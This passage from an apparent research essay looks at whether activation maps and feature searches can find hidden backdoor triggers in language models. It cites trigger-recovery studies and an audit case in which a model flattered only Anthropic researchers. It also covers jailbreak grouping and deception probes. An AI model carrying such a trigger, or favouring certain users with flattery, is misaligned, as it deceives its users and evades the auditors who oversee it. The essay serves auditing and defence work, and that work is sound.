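| Random prompts needed until about one combination is left | 920 | 180,000 | 26 million |

The last row is more feasible than the number of triples suggests, because a prompt with 100 active features covers 161,700 triples. A large developer could run 26 million short prompts. But if each feature were active on only one prompt in 1,000, the developer would need about 26 billion. With four conditions instead of three, even features active on 1% of prompts would require 3.4 billion prompts. Features in real text also aren't independent, so some combinations would almost never occur by chance. Someone would also have to judge all the answers, including code with flaws that an expert might miss.

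A search can't easily make gradual progress towards a hidden combination of features if the model behaves normally until every part is present. The closest evidence comes from Graham and colleagues, who searched for the secret phrases that made specially trained models give wrong answers. The better of two methods recovered the one-token phrase "flower" in 5.1% of cases. Neither method recovered "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". They attribute this to the search getting no reward until the whole phrase is in place. The comparison is only approximate because the phrases are sequences of tokens rather than combinations of features, and the search targeted the model's answers rather than its features.

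Another of their models gave wrong answers when the text suggested an audit. The search again failed completely until the researchers trained a probe on examples of the trigger and used it as the target, which raised the success rate to nearly 100%. The search could evidently find suitable text once it had the right internal target, but the researchers could supply that target only because they already knew the trigger.

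A tester can also search for text that activates a chosen pair of features. Cardoso and colleagues combined a feature for Marvel films with one for magnets and got text containing "Stark magnet", after the films' hero Tony Stark. Some other pairs could not be activated together because their patterns excluded each other. At 80 seconds each, trying all 50 million pairs would take one graphics processor 127 years, so the tester has to choose which pairs to try.

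### Who could know which combinations matter

One reply is that most combinations are irrelevant. Most pairings of a film with a scientific topic, for example, probably have no joint effect on the answer, so nobody needs to test them all. Software testers don't try every combination of inputs either. If only a few thousand combinations could matter, a tester could cover them all.

The reply's numbers are right, but someone has to know which few thousand combinations to choose. The person who planted the trigger knows but won't reveal it. Safety experts can list combinations that sound dangerous, such as weapons and instructions. This is useful for known harms, but the list wouldn't include a hospital, payments and Portuguese. The developers may be able to find the combination in the training data if they still have the data and the behaviour came from particular examples. An outside auditor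 usually has neither the training data nor a list of which combinations to test.

The model's output may reveal some of this. In one such conjunction from *AuditBench*, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, but not to other users. Chat alone rarely revealed this behaviour, and none of the tools that used internals helped. The tool that worked had the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. This succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one of the two kinds of model with milder training against confession, and in 14 of 16 on the other.

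In this case, text generated by the model was a better guide to the relevant combination than its activations. Using generated text may not work for a trigger that left no trace in it. A method that measures how pairs of features jointly affect the answer might also narrow the list of candidates, but it would first need a prompt that produces the dangerous effect or some sign of it.

### What an activation map adds without a guarantee

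Testers can still use a map of which states their prompts have reached. When a clearly labeled feature has never activated, they can write a prompt aimed at it. The label may be wrong, but trying the prompt takes only a few minutes. The map should record active features as well as gaps, because an unexpected activation can be just as useful, as the AI regulation case shows.

The map can also help group failures the tester has already found. If 500 jailbreaks activate nearly the same features, they may share a fault, and the developer can start with one example from the group. The developer could check the grouping by retraining, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did with images.

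Activations can also help testers decide where to spend limited time. NeuronFuzz ranks prompts before the model generates any output, and probes have detected signs of deception when the answers looked ordinary. A red team could use both to choose which conversations people should read first. It should also reserve some effort for prompts chosen without activation data, since an untested combination of familiar features looks like something the team has already tested.
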